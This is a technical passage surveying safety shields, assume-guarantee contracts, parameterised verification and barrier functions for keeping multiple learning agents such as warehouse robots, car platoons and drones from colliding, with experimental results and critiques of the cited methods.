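Each shield's game allows for requests from any combination of robots, so engineers can compute all the shields before training starts and don't need new ones when different robots arrive.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues prove safety case by case. If no robot crosses a border, each shield has allowed a safe combination of actions in its region, so the joint action is safe. If a robot crosses a border and both shields allow it, the crossing causes no violation in either region.

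A refused crossing is harder to handle, because orange remains in cell 4 after shield 2 has approved its departure. If shield 2 had already let another robot into that cell, the two would collide. Each shield's game therefore has to include the possibility that a robot asking to leave must stay, so shield 2 keeps other robots out of cell 4 until orange has left.

The same precaution prevents two robots from swapping cells across the border. If blue tries to move into cell 4 while orange tries to move into cell 3, shield 1 blocks orange because blue might still be in cell 3 at the next step. Shield 2 blocks blue for the same reason, so both robots stay where they are. This argument requires a default action that is always safe, such as a warehouse robot waiting in its cell. Aeroplanes can't use waiting as their default because they can't stop in mid-air.

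Small regions make the games much smaller. On a floor of 100 cells, four robots have 100 million joint states. A shield for a 3 × 3 block only needs to track which of the nine cells each robot is in, or that it is outside the block. If the block holds at most two robots at a time, there are 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of positions, however many robots use the rest of the floor.

### Higher penalties did not stop the collisions

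Before testing the shields, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues checked whether a large enough penalty for collisions would make them unnecessary. They raised the penalty as two robots learned to reach their targets on four grid maps, using either independent Q-learning or CQ-learning. In independent Q-learning, each robot learns on its own. In CQ-learning, the robots also act independently most of the time, but they take each other into account in situations where the algorithm has detected a conflict.

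With independent Q-learning, raising the penalty did not reliably eliminate collisions, and the robots took more steps to reach their targets. On two maps, MIT and SUNY, some robots learned to give up on their targets to avoid the penalty. CQ-learning did better, with collisions falling quickly at a fairly low penalty, but it did not reliably eliminate them either.

Yang and Yoshida obtained a similar result in 2026 with two agents on a 3 × 3 grid. Agents trained with a collision penalty crashed less often as training went on but did not stop crashing. They also reached their targets slightly less often than agents trained without the penalty. Shielded agents never collided during training.

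For the main comparison, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues gave each robot 100 points for reaching the target, −1 for each move, −10 for hitting a wall and −30 for hitting the other robot. They trained the robots for 1,000 episodes, then evaluated them over 10 more, in which the robots still explored 5% of the time. They repeated the whole experiment 10 times. Each factored shield covered a 3 × 3 block. The table gives the average reward, with the average number of collisions in brackets.

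| Map | Independent Q-learning | CQ-learning | CQ-learning, centralised shield | CQ-learning, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | −10.2 (20.3) | 89.5 (0.4) | 93.9 (0) | 93.7 (0) |
| Pentagon | −19.2 (11.6) | 89.0 (0.2) | 88.4 (0) | 84.9 (0) |
| MIT | 77.3 (0) | 30.4 (0.9) | 73.9 (0) | 38.0 (0) |
| SUNY | −160.2 (72.6) | 84.8 (0.3) | 88.4 (0) | 83.8 (0) |

Neither design allowed a collision on any map. The centralised shield also increased the reward of CQ-learning on three of the four maps, with the largest increase on MIT. Without a shield, independent Q-learning avoided collisions on MIT and earned the highest reward there, but it averaged 72.6 collisions on SUNY.

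ElSayed-Aly and colleagues conclude that the two designs produce policies of similar quality. The results fit that conclusion on ISR, and roughly on Pentagon and SUNY, but on MIT the robots with factored shields earned about half as much reward as those with the centralised shield. The researchers suggest that switching between shields can cause delays, but delay explains little of this gap, because the robots took 30.0 steps on average with factored shields and 28.4 with the centralised one.

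The researchers computed every shield in these tests in under two minutes on an ordinary computer, but they failed to compute centralised shields for more than two robots on the same maps.

Another test of factored shields used four agents in a different environment, an open plane divided into steps of 0.1 units. Each shield covered a 5 × 5 block of positions. The agents learned with MADDPG, a deep-learning algorithm in which each agent trains models of the others' policies. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents had about 207 collisions in the "cross" layout (about 1 per 100 episodes) and 14,419 in the "antipodal" layout (about 72 per 100). Agents with factored shields had no collisions in either layout.

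The shields had little effect on reward in the cross layout, but in the antipodal layout the unshielded agents received more reward than the shielded ones. Each collision deducted only 1 point, so they could collide many times and still score higher. These early results all come from simulations with at most four agents.

### Waiting at the border

Factored shields can slow traffic down. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a shield has no information about whether its neighbour will admit a departing robot. So it blocks some safe moves, and robots get stuck near the borders.

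Factored shields can greatly reduce flow. Suppose a line of robots drives from left to right through the corridor, each directly behind the next. A centralised shield can let the whole line advance one cell per step. With factored shields, a robot in cell 2 may not enter cell 3 while the robot there is still requesting to leave, so it has to wait one step for the cell to empty. One robot then crosses the border every two steps instead of every step, which halves the corridor's capacity. The safety proof sets no limit on such delays, so two robots that keep requesting to swap cells across a border can wait forever.

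The position of the borders therefore matters. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues drew them by hand, using what they knew about each problem, and left automatic methods for dividing the floor to future work.

Factored shields also save less computation where robots gather. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that the design scales well only if very few agents interact. In a 5 × 5 block, each robot has 26 possible positions, counting "outside" as one. The shield must cover 676 combinations of positions for two robots and about 8 billion for seven. A designer could limit the block to two robots at a time, but near a busy loading bay the others would then have to wait a long time outside.

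### Shields that merge and split

Xiao and colleagues remove the fixed borders. In their method, dynamic shielding, each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach in the next *k* steps. At every step the algorithm groups agents by position. It merges the shields of agents that come close together into one that accounts for all their positions, so no border lies between them. When the agents move apart, it splits the shield again to save computation. It also computes a new shield when the old one expires or when an agent is about to leave the area the old one covers.

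The first experiment compared dynamic and factored shields on four grid maps with four robots each. Neither type allowed a collision during training. Robots with dynamic shields earned higher rewards and reached their targets in fewer steps than those with factored shields, and their final performance was comparable to that of robots without shields.

The next tests took place in an unbounded, continuous space, where agents had momentum and needed more distance to brake at higher speeds. Factored shields cannot work there because they would have to be computed in advance for the whole space. Xiao and colleagues compared dynamic shields against two alternatives, a safety term in the reward and barrier functions, which constrain an agent's motion to keep it inside a safe set. All three versions used MADDPG. The table gives average results for a task in which the agents cooperate to reach their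 targets.

| Agents | Dynamic shields: reward | Barrier functions: reward | Safety term: reward | Safety term: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −77 | −75 | −84 | 1.3 |
| 8 | −112 | −118 | −119 | 10.0 |
| 12 | −129 | −138 | −141 | 38.2 |

Dynamic shields and barrier functions both prevented all collisions. With only the safety term, collisions rose about 29-fold as the group grew from 4 to 12 agents, while the number of pairs that could collide rose only 11-fold, from 6 to 66.

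Xiao and colleagues take the growing difference in reward between dynamic shields and barrier functions as a sign that their shields are less conservative. The evidence is weak. With 12 agents, the difference was 9 points, about as large as the variation they report between runs. In a second task, which included adversaries, it was only 3 points.

### What happens after *k* steps

Looking only *k* steps ahead keeps the computation short enough to run while the agents move, but Brorholt and colleagues object that it does not guarantee safety beyond those steps.

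Suppose a robot moves 4 cells per step and can reduce its speed by 1 at each step. It needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells to stop. If a wall leaves it only 5 free cells, a shield that looks two steps ahead detects no collision, because the robot can brake and move 3 cells, then 2. But the robot is then next to the wall and still has to move 1 cell in the third step, so a new shield computed at that point has no safe action. The winning region of the full game would have excluded the starting state, just as the tank's shield keeps the valve shut above 93 litres.

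Xiao and colleagues' proof that their method is safe at every step has a gap. It shows that each shield keeps the agents safe until the next one replaces it, but not that the next shield will always start from a state in which a safe action exists. The gap closes if the agents can always stop within *k* steps and are safe once they have stopped. On a grid, robots that can stay in their cells meet this condition, so a short lookahead is enough. For fast vehicles, *k* has to cover at least the full braking time.

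The last experiment tested the method with less prior knowledge. Xiao and colleagues replaced the known dynamics with a small neural network, which learned to predict each agent's next position from 300,000 sample runs. They also removed the agents' brake action. With shields, the safety rate dropped by no more than 5% as the group grew from four agents to eight, and it stayed above 90%. Without shields it dropped by 10% in one task and 20% in the other. (The printed formula for the safety rate counts steps with a collision, but the discussion treats a higher rate as safer.)

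A rate of 90% would mean a collision in one step out of ten, which is far from a guarantee. The researchers changed the model and the brakes at the same time, so the result doesn't show which change caused the collisions. They acknowledge that errors in a learned model can build up over several steps and weaken the guarantee.

Computing time is another open problem. If all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a single centralised shield. In the test with 12 agents and six actions each, that shield would have to handle over 2 billion joint actions in every state. A merged shield is also largest when the agents are most crowded and need an answer quickly. Xiao and colleagues did not analyse how the computing time grows.

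Later experiments with other kinds of shield have also used small groups. Chatterji and Acar varied the number of agents from two to five in their hunting game, and Yang and Yoshida's grids had two or three agents and at most 25 cells. In their 2026 experiments, Adalat and colleagues used a shielded, centrally controlled team as an upper benchmark for reward and looked for ways to approach its performance without central control. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a Python tool for computing shields, suggests handling larger groups with assume-guarantee reasoning. In this approach, each agent's shield relies on guarantees from the others.

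## A platoon of cars: guarantees built from promises between neighbours

Assume-guarantee reasoning lets the safety proof for one agent rely on promises from others. Brorholt and colleagues used it to build shields for a platoon, a line of cars in a single lane. Their guarantee covers collisions and the gaps between cars, but not how long a journey takes.

The platoon has ten cars, numbered from 1 at the back to 10 at the front. Car 10 accelerates and brakes at random, and a learning agent drives each of the other nine. Once a second, every agent chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². Speeds stay between −10 m/s (reversing) and 20 m/s. The agent in car *i* observes its own speed, the speed of car *i* + 1 in front and the distance *dᵢ* between the two. If two cars touch, both stop and no longer respond to their agents. The safety property is □ (0 < *dᵢ* < 200 m) for every car *i* from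 1 to 9, so no car may ever hit the one in front or fall 200 m behind it.

### Why a middle car has no shield of its own

One way to divide the property is to require each car to keep its own distance *dᵢ* within the limits. This works for car 1, which has no car behind it, but it fails for car 5. Car 4 can drive into car 5 from behind, and car 5 can't prevent this, because it can only speed up until it gets too close to car 6. After the crash, car 5 stands still and can't avoid car 6 if car 6 reverses. Whatever car 5 does, some sequence of events can therefore break its property, so no shield for car 5 exists. Letting car 5 observe its distance to car 4 wouldn't help, since car 5 has no control over car 4.

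A shield does exist if car 5 can assume that car 4 will never hit it. Car 4's shield enforces this, because car 4 is responsible for keeping *d*₄ above zero. The algorithm can therefore leave the possibility of car 4 hitting car 5 out of the model it uses to compute car 5's shield. Drivers reason in much the same way when they watch the car in front and trust the driver behind to watch them.

### A chain of promises

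Researchers write ⟨*A*⟩ *C* ⟨*G*⟩ for "if assumption *A* holds, component *C* guarantees *G*". The classic rule for *n* components is:

if ⟨true⟩ *C*₁ ⟨*G*₁⟩, ⟨*G*₁⟩ *C*₂ ⟨*G*₂⟩, …, ⟨*Gₙ*₋₁⟩ *Cₙ* ⟨φ⟩, then ⟨true⟩ *C*₁ ‖ *C*₂ ‖ … ‖ *Cₙ* ⟨φ⟩

The symbol ‖ means the components run together. The first component guarantees *G*₁ without assuming anything, the second guarantees *G*₂ assuming *G*₁, and so on until the last guarantees the safety property φ.

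Brorholt and colleagues adapted this rule to shields. Each agent *i* has its own property φ*ᵢ* and may assume the properties of all agents with lower numbers. In principle, the algorithm takes the model of the whole platoon, deletes every move that would break an assumed property, reduces the result to what agent *i* can observe, and computes an ordinary shield for φ*ᵢ*. They proved that the shields together enforce all the individual properties, and therefore the shared one. The cars don't need to communicate while driving.

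The proof proceeds one car at a time. Car 1's shield relies on no assumptions about the other cars, so car 1 never hits car 2. The assumption that car 2's shield relies on is therefore true, so car 2 never hits car 3, and the same argument continues to car 9.

This argument would have no first step if the promises formed a cycle. Suppose both cars at the crossing promise that there will be no crash, and each relies on the other's promise. When the algorithm computes car 1's shield, it deletes the joint action in which both cars go, because car 2 has promised not to crash. Going therefore appears safe for car 1. By the same reasoning, going appears safe for car 2, so both cars go and crash. Numbering the agents and letting each rely only on promises from lower-numbered agents prevents such cycles.

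On a public road, however, car 1 has traffic behind it. A lorry without a shield could hit it, and the proofs for all nine cars would then no longer hold, because each depends directly or indirectly on car 1's promise.

### Seconds instead of hours

The chain saves a lot of computation. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a centralised shield for just three cars, two of them with agents, and stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the work done. When they shrank the problem by lowering the maximum distance from 200 m to 50 m, the centralised shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds.

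Computing a shield for one car with the full 200 m limit took 6.5 seconds. All nine agents observe the same kinds of quantities and have the same kind of property, so the researchers reused this shield for every car. A longer platoon would need no further computation.

A centralised shield could still permit more, such as letting two cars drive closer together by making them brake at the same moment, whereas a separate shield has to account for the car in front braking while its own car does not.

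Designers also have to find suitable promises by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art. In the platoon, the shared property already consists of one requirement for each car. Their other test, a network of ten chemical production units, needed an extra promise. No unit's tank may overflow, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run empty. Unit 9 can't keep its tank from running empty on its own, because its one external supplier can't cover the highest possible demand. The researchers therefore required every unit to keep some material in its tank, although the shared property requires this only of units 9 and 10. With that promise, computing all the shields took less than a second.

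### Training the cars one at a time

The promises also make learning easier. Since the shields stop car 8 from hitting car 9, nothing that happens behind car 9 affects what car 9's agent observes. Car 9 can therefore finish training before car 8 starts. Brorholt and colleagues call this method cascading learning. Car 9 first learns to follow the randomly driven leader. The algorithm then freezes car 9's policy, car 8 learns to follow car 9, and so on back to car 1.

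More generally, agent *i* depends on agent *j* if changing *j*'s policy can affect the probability of what *i* observes. Cascading learning works only if these dependencies form no cycle. While one agent trains, the agents not yet trained can act at random, because their actions do not affect its observations. Each agent therefore trains under the same conditions it will meet in the finished platoon, which removes the non-stationarity that independent learners face.

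The learned policies may not be best for the platoon as a whole. Car 9, for example, learns only to keep its own gap short and isn't rewarded for driving more smoothly to help the cars behind. If each agent finds a unique optimal policy for itself, the policies are still Pareto optimal, meaning that replacing any one of them raises the expected cost of at least one agent.

In the experiment, each agent's cost was the sum of its distances to the car in front over 100 seconds, so driving closer lowered the cost. The table gives the total for all nine agents. The average gap is that total divided by 900 (nine agents times 100 one-second readings).

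| Policy | Shielded | Total cost | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among permitted actions | Yes | 71,871 | about 80 m |
| Cascading learning | Yes | 26,435 | about 29 m |
| Best unshielded policy | No | 16,854 | at most about 19 m |

A single shielded policy for all nine cars did only slightly better than random choice, and more training didn't improve it. With three actions per car, it had to choose among 3⁹ = 19,683 joint actions.

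The unshielded cars learned with MAPPO, a widely used deep-learning algorithm for multiple agents. They received a penalty of 1,600 for every step in an unsafe state. Brorholt and colleagues chose this figure by starting at 100 and doubling it until safety began to worsen. Results varied widely between runs, and even at the end of training the cost was often above 100,000, mainly because of penalties. In the best run, the cars drove very close together, at the risk of crashing.

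The shielded cars thus drove about 10 m farther apart than the best unshielded ones. The guarantee does not explain the whole gap, because the two groups also used different learning algorithms. In the chemical plant, shielded agents trained with cascading learning did better than the best unshielded policy, with a cost of 172 compared with 291. Central learning with shields reached 292.

### When two promises depend on each other

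Some useful promises can't be ordered so that each relies only on earlier ones, because they rely on each other. Suppose two cars controlled by agents are to drive closer together. The front car promises never to stop abruptly, and the rear car promises never to hit it. At a short distance, the rear car can keep its promise only if the front car keeps its own. The front car also relies on the rear car, because a collision from behind would bring it to an abrupt stop.

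This cycle need not cause a crash. If both promises have held so far and the cars still have enough room, each car can choose an action that keeps both promises for one more step, and the same argument applies at the next step. At the crossing, each car instead relied on the other's promise about the same step in which both were choosing.

Adalat and colleagues developed a method that accepts cycles of the harmless kind and excludes the others. It uses a contract, which contains one promise for each agent. Each promise φ*ᵢ* is a safety property in temporal logic, written in terms of facts assigned to agent *i*. The algorithm checks a contract and derives the action masks as follows:

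1. Check that the promises together imply the shared safety property Φ, that is, φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φ*ₙ* ⇒ Φ.
2. Turn each promise into a monitor, a small automaton that enters a bad state as soon as nothing can repair a breach of the promise.
3. Combine the monitors with the model of the environment. A state of this product is (*s*, *q*₁, …, *qₙ*), where *s* is the state of the environment and *qᵢ* is the state of monitor *i*.
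4. Let *W* be the set of all product states. Delete every state in which a monitor is bad. Also delete every state that has no non-empty masks *M*₁, …, *Mₙ* such that all joint actions in *M*₁ × … × *Mₙ* lead only to states in *W*. Repeat with the smaller *W* until nothing more can be deleted.
5. Certify the contract if the starting state is still in *W*. For every state in *W*, choose one suitable set of masks, preferring larger ones, and give each agent its own mask.

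The final *W* is called the greatest fixed point, because it is the largest set that step 4 leaves unchanged. Safety follows by induction, because the masks keep the system in *W*, where no promise is broken.

This check certifies all the promises at once, and it never removes a joint action from the model because a promise rules it out. If both cars at the crossing promise that there will be no crash, step 4 still covers the joint action in which both go. That action leads to a bad state, so at most one of the two masks can include "go".

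### Holding the door open

One of the tests, Pressure Plate, takes place on a 7 × 4 grid with two doors. Each door is open only while a robot called a holder stands on that door's plate. A third robot, the runner, must pass through both doors to reach a goal. The shared safety property requires that, until someone reaches the goal, whenever the runner is in a doorway or beyond it, it has a route back to the near side of that door.

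The runner can't guarantee this alone. If a holder steps off its plate, the door closes and the runner is trapped. A mask that is safe whatever the holders do must keep the runner out of both doorways, so the runner never reaches the goal.

The certified contract contains three promises. Each holder promises not to abandon its plate before the goal is reached, and the runner promises to keep a way back. The runner's mask can now include moves through a door that a holder holds open. The contract doesn't ensure that the runner arrives, because nothing in it forces the runner to move.

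In this example, only the runner relies on another agent's promise. A holder can keep its promise by standing still, whatever the runner does. An ordered chain like the platoon's, with the holders first and the runner last, could therefore express the same agreement.

### Choosing among certified contracts

Several contracts may be safe but lead to different rewards. Adalat and colleagues therefore build a library of certified contracts before training, and a bandit algorithm chooses among them during training. Bandit algorithms choose repeatedly between options whose rewards are unknown, balancing those that have given the highest rewards against those they have tried less.

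The agents train under one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes, and the algorithm records the team's average reward. Once it has tried every contract, it picks the one with the highest score:

score(*C*) = *m_C* + β √( log(1 + *N*) / *N_C* )

Here *m_C* is the average reward under contract *C*, *N_C* is the number of blocks trained under it and *N* is the total number of blocks, with a minimum of 1. All three give older blocks less weight, because the agents keep learning and old results become outdated. The second term favours contracts with few recent trials, and β sets how strongly.

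This exploration is safe because the library contains only certified contracts and the agents switch contracts only between episodes, when the environment returns to a starting state that the new contract covers. Cars in continuous service on a street have no such resets, so before switching they would have to stop or reach some other state from which the new contract is safe.

Adalat and colleagues proved that if some contract in the library permits an optimal safe policy, the best result achievable with the library equals that policy's result. They didn't prove that the bandit finds this contract or that the agents learn the policy.

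### Six small environments

The experiments compared contracts against masks that must be safe whatever the other agents do. Adalat and colleagues call these masks factorised shields, although each one covers an agent rather than a region of the floor. The table lists the six environments, how many candidate contracts the search examined and how many it certified.

| Environment | Agents | Shared safety property | Considered | Certified |
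|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 2, behind a random leader | every gap stays within its limits | 12,001 | 22 |
| Flatland (railway) | 2 | no train is deadlocked | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | no attempt to load food fails | 4,097 | 390 |
| Connector (routing) | 2 | reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | 2 | empty robots give way to deliveries | 1,369 | 16 |
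| Pressure Plate | 3 | the runner can always get back | 2 | 1 |

Only Car Platoon tests collision avoidance. In the other environments, the simulator resolves conflicting moves, and the properties mostly concern who gives way to whom. This makes the results more relevant to blocked traffic than those of most work on shields. In Flatland, deadlock also counts as a safety violation.

For Connector, RWARE and Pressure Plate, no set of worst-case masks could enforce the shared property. In Connector, for example, one agent has to keep its reserved route clear but can't force another agent off it. In the other three environments, worst-case masks existed, but agents with contracts earned more reward, nearly as much as the shielded team under central control. Each result comes from three runs of a million steps. Training with contracts took about as long as training with worst-case masks, not counting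 the time to build the library.

The experiments are weaker evidence for the bandit, because it had few distinct alternatives to choose from. Of the contracts that the search kept, at most two per environment required more than the shared property itself. None did in RWARE, so the benefit there seems to have come from certifying the robots' promises together.

The method also requires a finite model that matches the real environment exactly in everything that affects safety. It searches only short formulas, with at most two levels of nesting in the experiments, so it can miss a useful contract. Each agent must be able to work out its own mask from its observations and the name of the current contract, or it would need communication.

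Scale is the largest obstacle. The product in step 3 contains the joint state of all the agents and their monitors, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents. The ordered chain avoids this growth by computing each shield from one agent's view. Its platoon had nine agents and speeds up to 20 m/s, while the contract version had two agents and speeds up to 2 m/s.

### A proof for every length of platoon

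Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved that cars on a straight motorway never collide, however many cars and lanes there are. They treated time and position as continuous and proved the two-car case with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine physical motion with control decisions.

The two-car case has a leader ℓ and a follower *f*, at positions *x* and with speeds *v*. Every car can brake at a rate of at least *b* but never more than *B*, and can accelerate at up to *A*. It receives new information and reacts within ε seconds. The follower is safely behind the leader if it is behind it and

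*x_f* + *v_f*² / 2*b* < *x_ℓ* + *v_ℓ*² / 2*B*

The left side is where the follower would stop with the weakest allowed brakes, and the right side is where the leader would stop with the strongest. The follower may always brake. It may choose any other acceleration only if the condition still holds after adding a margin for its reaction time to the left side:

(*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v_f*)

The margin covers the case in which the follower accelerates as hard as it can for ε seconds while the leader is already braking.

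For example, suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s, with *b* = 5 m/s², *B* = 8 m/s², *A* = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s. The difference in braking distance is 90 − 56.25 = 33.75 m and the margin is 21.35 m, so the follower needs a gap of about 55 m to hold its speed. With cars 5 m long, one lane then carries about 1,800 cars an hour. If every car braked at exactly 8 m/s², a gap of 19 m would be enough, and the lane could carry about 4,500. In this example, uncertainty about other cars' brakes adds more to the gap than the reaction time does.

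Loos and colleagues extended the proof to a whole lane by writing each car's position as *x*(*i*) and proving statements about all *i* rather than a fixed list of cars. If every car starts safely behind the one in front, every car stays safely behind all the cars ahead of it. The proof needs no separate assumption about the traffic behind a car, because all cars follow the same rule. Reaction delays can't add up to a crash, since each car keeps enough room to stop even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The argument builds on the two-car result, so engineers who change the controller only need to redo the proof for two cars.

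Cars may also change lanes. A car can leave a lane at any time, but it can enter only if it will be safely behind its new leader and its new follower will be safely behind it. During the change, the car counts as being in both lanes. This rule avoids conflicting requests. If merging cars asked others to make room, a car between two of them could be asked to speed up and slow down at the same time.

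The rule doesn't guarantee that a merging car will ever find a gap. With the numbers above, the car needs 67.5 m plus its own length between its new neighbours. If it takes a gap that size, it and the car behind must brake until they have their full margins again. The proof shows that this braking causes no collision, but it doesn't rule out the braking growing stronger along the line of cars.

Raising the reaction time ε from 0.5 to 1 second in the example increases the required gap from 55 m to 77 m. Where cars receive their information by radio, a longer time limit makes it more likely that an update arrives in time, but lowers the maximum safe acceleration (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013, *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*).

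### Checking two trains to cover any number

Another approach is to find a cutoff, a number of agents *c* such that a property holds for *c* agents exactly when it holds for every larger number. A model checker, a program that examines every reachable state of a model, then has to examine only a small system. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) introduced a cutoff method for agents that all change state in the same way at the same time. Kouvaros and Lomuscio removed this restriction the same year in *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*.

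In the example, any number of trains share a tunnel with room for one. A controller turns the signal red when a train enters and green when it leaves. The property is that whenever a train is in the tunnel, it knows that no other train is there. "Knows" means that all other trains are outside the tunnel in every reachable state that the train cannot distinguish from the current one.

Two trains are enough to check this. Each time a train leaves the tunnel, the controller returns to green, the state it was in before the train arrived. A third train passing through therefore has no lasting effect on the first two. Deleting it from any run leaves a run that two trains could have produced alone, so if a large system could violate the property, a system of two trains could too. Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved that the argument works whenever the controller is ready for every shared action a train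 can reach. The cutoff is then 2 or the number of agents the property mentions, whichever is larger.

Their program checked the two-train system in under 0.1 seconds. Without the cutoff, checking 60 trains took 1,317 seconds, and checking 80 took longer than the one-hour limit.

Some systems have no cutoff. Kouvaros and Lomuscio give an example in which an agent can complete another lap only after a different agent has moved to a state it never leaves. The number of possible laps depends on the number of agents, so each additional agent makes new behaviour possible. For similar reasons, their logic leaves out the operator "next", which could be used to count agents and would make the problem undecidable.

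Even with such restrictions, no algorithm can settle every case. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016), in *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems*, gave cutoff procedures for three classes of system but noted that the general problem is undecidable. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) points out that the procedures for two of these classes stop without a result if no cutoff exists.

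### How similar the agents have to be

Proofs that hold for any number of agents depend on the agents being alike in some way. The cutoff proof for the trains requires every train to be a copy of one finite template. The motorway proof allows cars to differ, but they must all use the same rule for choosing their acceleration and stay within the same limits on braking, acceleration and reaction time. It also assumes that each car has accurate information about the car in front, that its chosen acceleration takes effect at once, and that the road is straight.

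A single exception can cause a crash. Suppose the follower in the example has worn brakes that slow it at only 4 m/s², below the assumed minimum of 5 m/s². It needs 112.5 m to stop from 30 m/s. If the leader, 55 m ahead, brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 56.25 m. That is 111.25 m from where the follower began braking, so the follower hits it even if both cars brake at the same instant.

Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) allows some agents to be faulty, as long as the ratio of faulty to working agents stays below a threshold. The paper uses its method to find that threshold for an algorithm that gathers a swarm of robots. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) covers systems that agents can join and leave while the system is running.

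Learning creates a further difficulty, because independent learners that start as copies soon behave differently. The proofs can still apply if the template describes everything a shield permits instead of what one policy does. The motorway rule already has this form, since it allows each car a range of accelerations, and a learner could choose any of them without affecting the proof.

Other researchers verify the trained neural networks themselves. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extended parameterised verification to any number of agents that combine neural networks with symbolic rules. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) presents a method for systems of several neural agents with memory in an uncertain environment. The method covers systems that can be described by a finite set of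 piecewise-linear constraints, including networks built from ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. These proofs apply to particular networks, so a network changed by further training needs a new proof.

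## Drones in open space: barrier functions and learned safety filters

Drones in open air have no lanes or grid cells. In the motorway proof, each car only had to stay safely behind the car in front, but a drone can approach another from any direction. A finite shield is also impractical, because current shielding methods handle at most billions of states. If a designer divides a space of 100 × 100 × 30 m into cells 10 cm wide, one drone has 300 million possible positions and two drones have 90 quadrillion joint positions, before counting their speeds.

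Control engineers use barrier functions instead. A barrier function assigns each state a number that is non-negative on a safe set. Limiting how fast this number can fall keeps the system in that set. The drones only have to satisfy an inequality that depends on their current state, so the method doesn't require listing all the states. The guarantees in this section cover only collisions, not whether a drone reaches its destination or how long it is delayed.

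### A speed limit that depends on distance

Suppose two drones respond to velocity commands immediately and must stay at least *D* apart. With positions *p*₁ and *p*₂, a suitable barrier function is

*h* = ‖*p*₁ − *p*₂‖² − *D*²

It is positive when the drones are more than *D* apart and zero at exactly *D*. The rate condition is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a positive constant. The condition lets *h* fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. If *h* starts at or above zero, it follows that *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), which is never negative. As with a shield, the proof doesn't depend on the drones' policies, only on their commands satisfying the condition.

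The condition amounts to a speed limit. Let *d* be the distance between the drones and *c* their closing speed, the rate at which *d* shrinks. Then *h* = *d*² − *D*² and d*h*/d*t* = −2*dc*, so the condition becomes

*c* ≤ α(*d*² − *D*²) / 2*d*

The table gives the limit for *D* = 1 m and α = 1 per second.

| Distance | *h* | Highest closing speed | Half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 8 | 1.33 m/s | 0.67 m/s |
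| 2 m | 3 | 0.75 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.25 | 0.42 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.21 | 0.10 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limit applies only to the speed at which the drones approach each other, so they can circle each other at any speed. A larger α lets them approach faster and slow down later. With α = 2, the limit is 2.67 m/s when the drones are 3 m apart.

### Sharing the limit between two drones

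The limit applies to the two drones together. The simplest way to divide it is for each drone to approach the other at no more than half the limit, or 0.67 m/s at a distance of 3 m. Each drone can calculate its half from the distance alone, without exchanging messages.

Equal sharing assumes that both drones stay within their half of the speed limit. If drone 1 keeps to 0.67 m/s but drone 2 flies towards it at 2 m/s, the closing speed is 2.67 m/s, twice the limit. The halves therefore form a contract, which is safe to rely on, unlike the circular promises at the crossing, because each drone can stay within its half by controlling its own speed.

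Without the promise, drone 1 has to allow for the worst its neighbour can do. If drone 2 can fly at 2 m/s, drone 1 must back away at 0.67 m/s when they are 3 m apart, and it can hover safely only when they are more than 4.24 m apart. If there is a wall or a third drone behind it, drone 1 may not have room to back away.

Equal shares also waste capacity. When drone 2 hovers, it uses none of its half, but drone 1 is still limited to an approach speed of 0.67 m/s.

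### Correcting all the drones at once

A central computer can divide the limit according to what each drone wants to do. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, start from such a design. Their safety filter collects the command *ûᵢ* that each robot proposes and replaces it with a command *uᵢ* by solving

minimise Σ ‖*uᵢ* − *ûᵢ*‖² subject to *Aᵢⱼ* *u* ≤ *bᵢⱼ* for every pair *i*, *j*, with each *uᵢ* within the robot's limits

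Here *u* lists all the robots' commands, and *Aᵢⱼ* and *bᵢⱼ* express the barrier condition for robots *i* and *j*. Because the condition is linear in the commands and the quantity to minimise is a sum of squares, the problem is a quadratic programme, which standard software can solve quickly. If the proposed commands are already safe, the filter leaves them unchanged.

For example, suppose drone 1 wants to fly at 2 m/s towards drone 2, which is hovering 3 m away. The closing speed is 0.67 m/s too high. The filter slows drone 1 to 1.67 m/s and makes drone 2 back away at 0.33 m/s, because splitting the correction gives the smallest sum of squared velocity changes. Drone 1 can fly 1 m/s faster than with equal shares, but drone 2 has to move.

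Drone 2 could not have computed this command from the drones' positions alone, because it depends on drone 1's intention. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) prove in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* that no decentralised policy can exactly reproduce the central filter's output when a drone's observations do not reveal its neighbour's intention.

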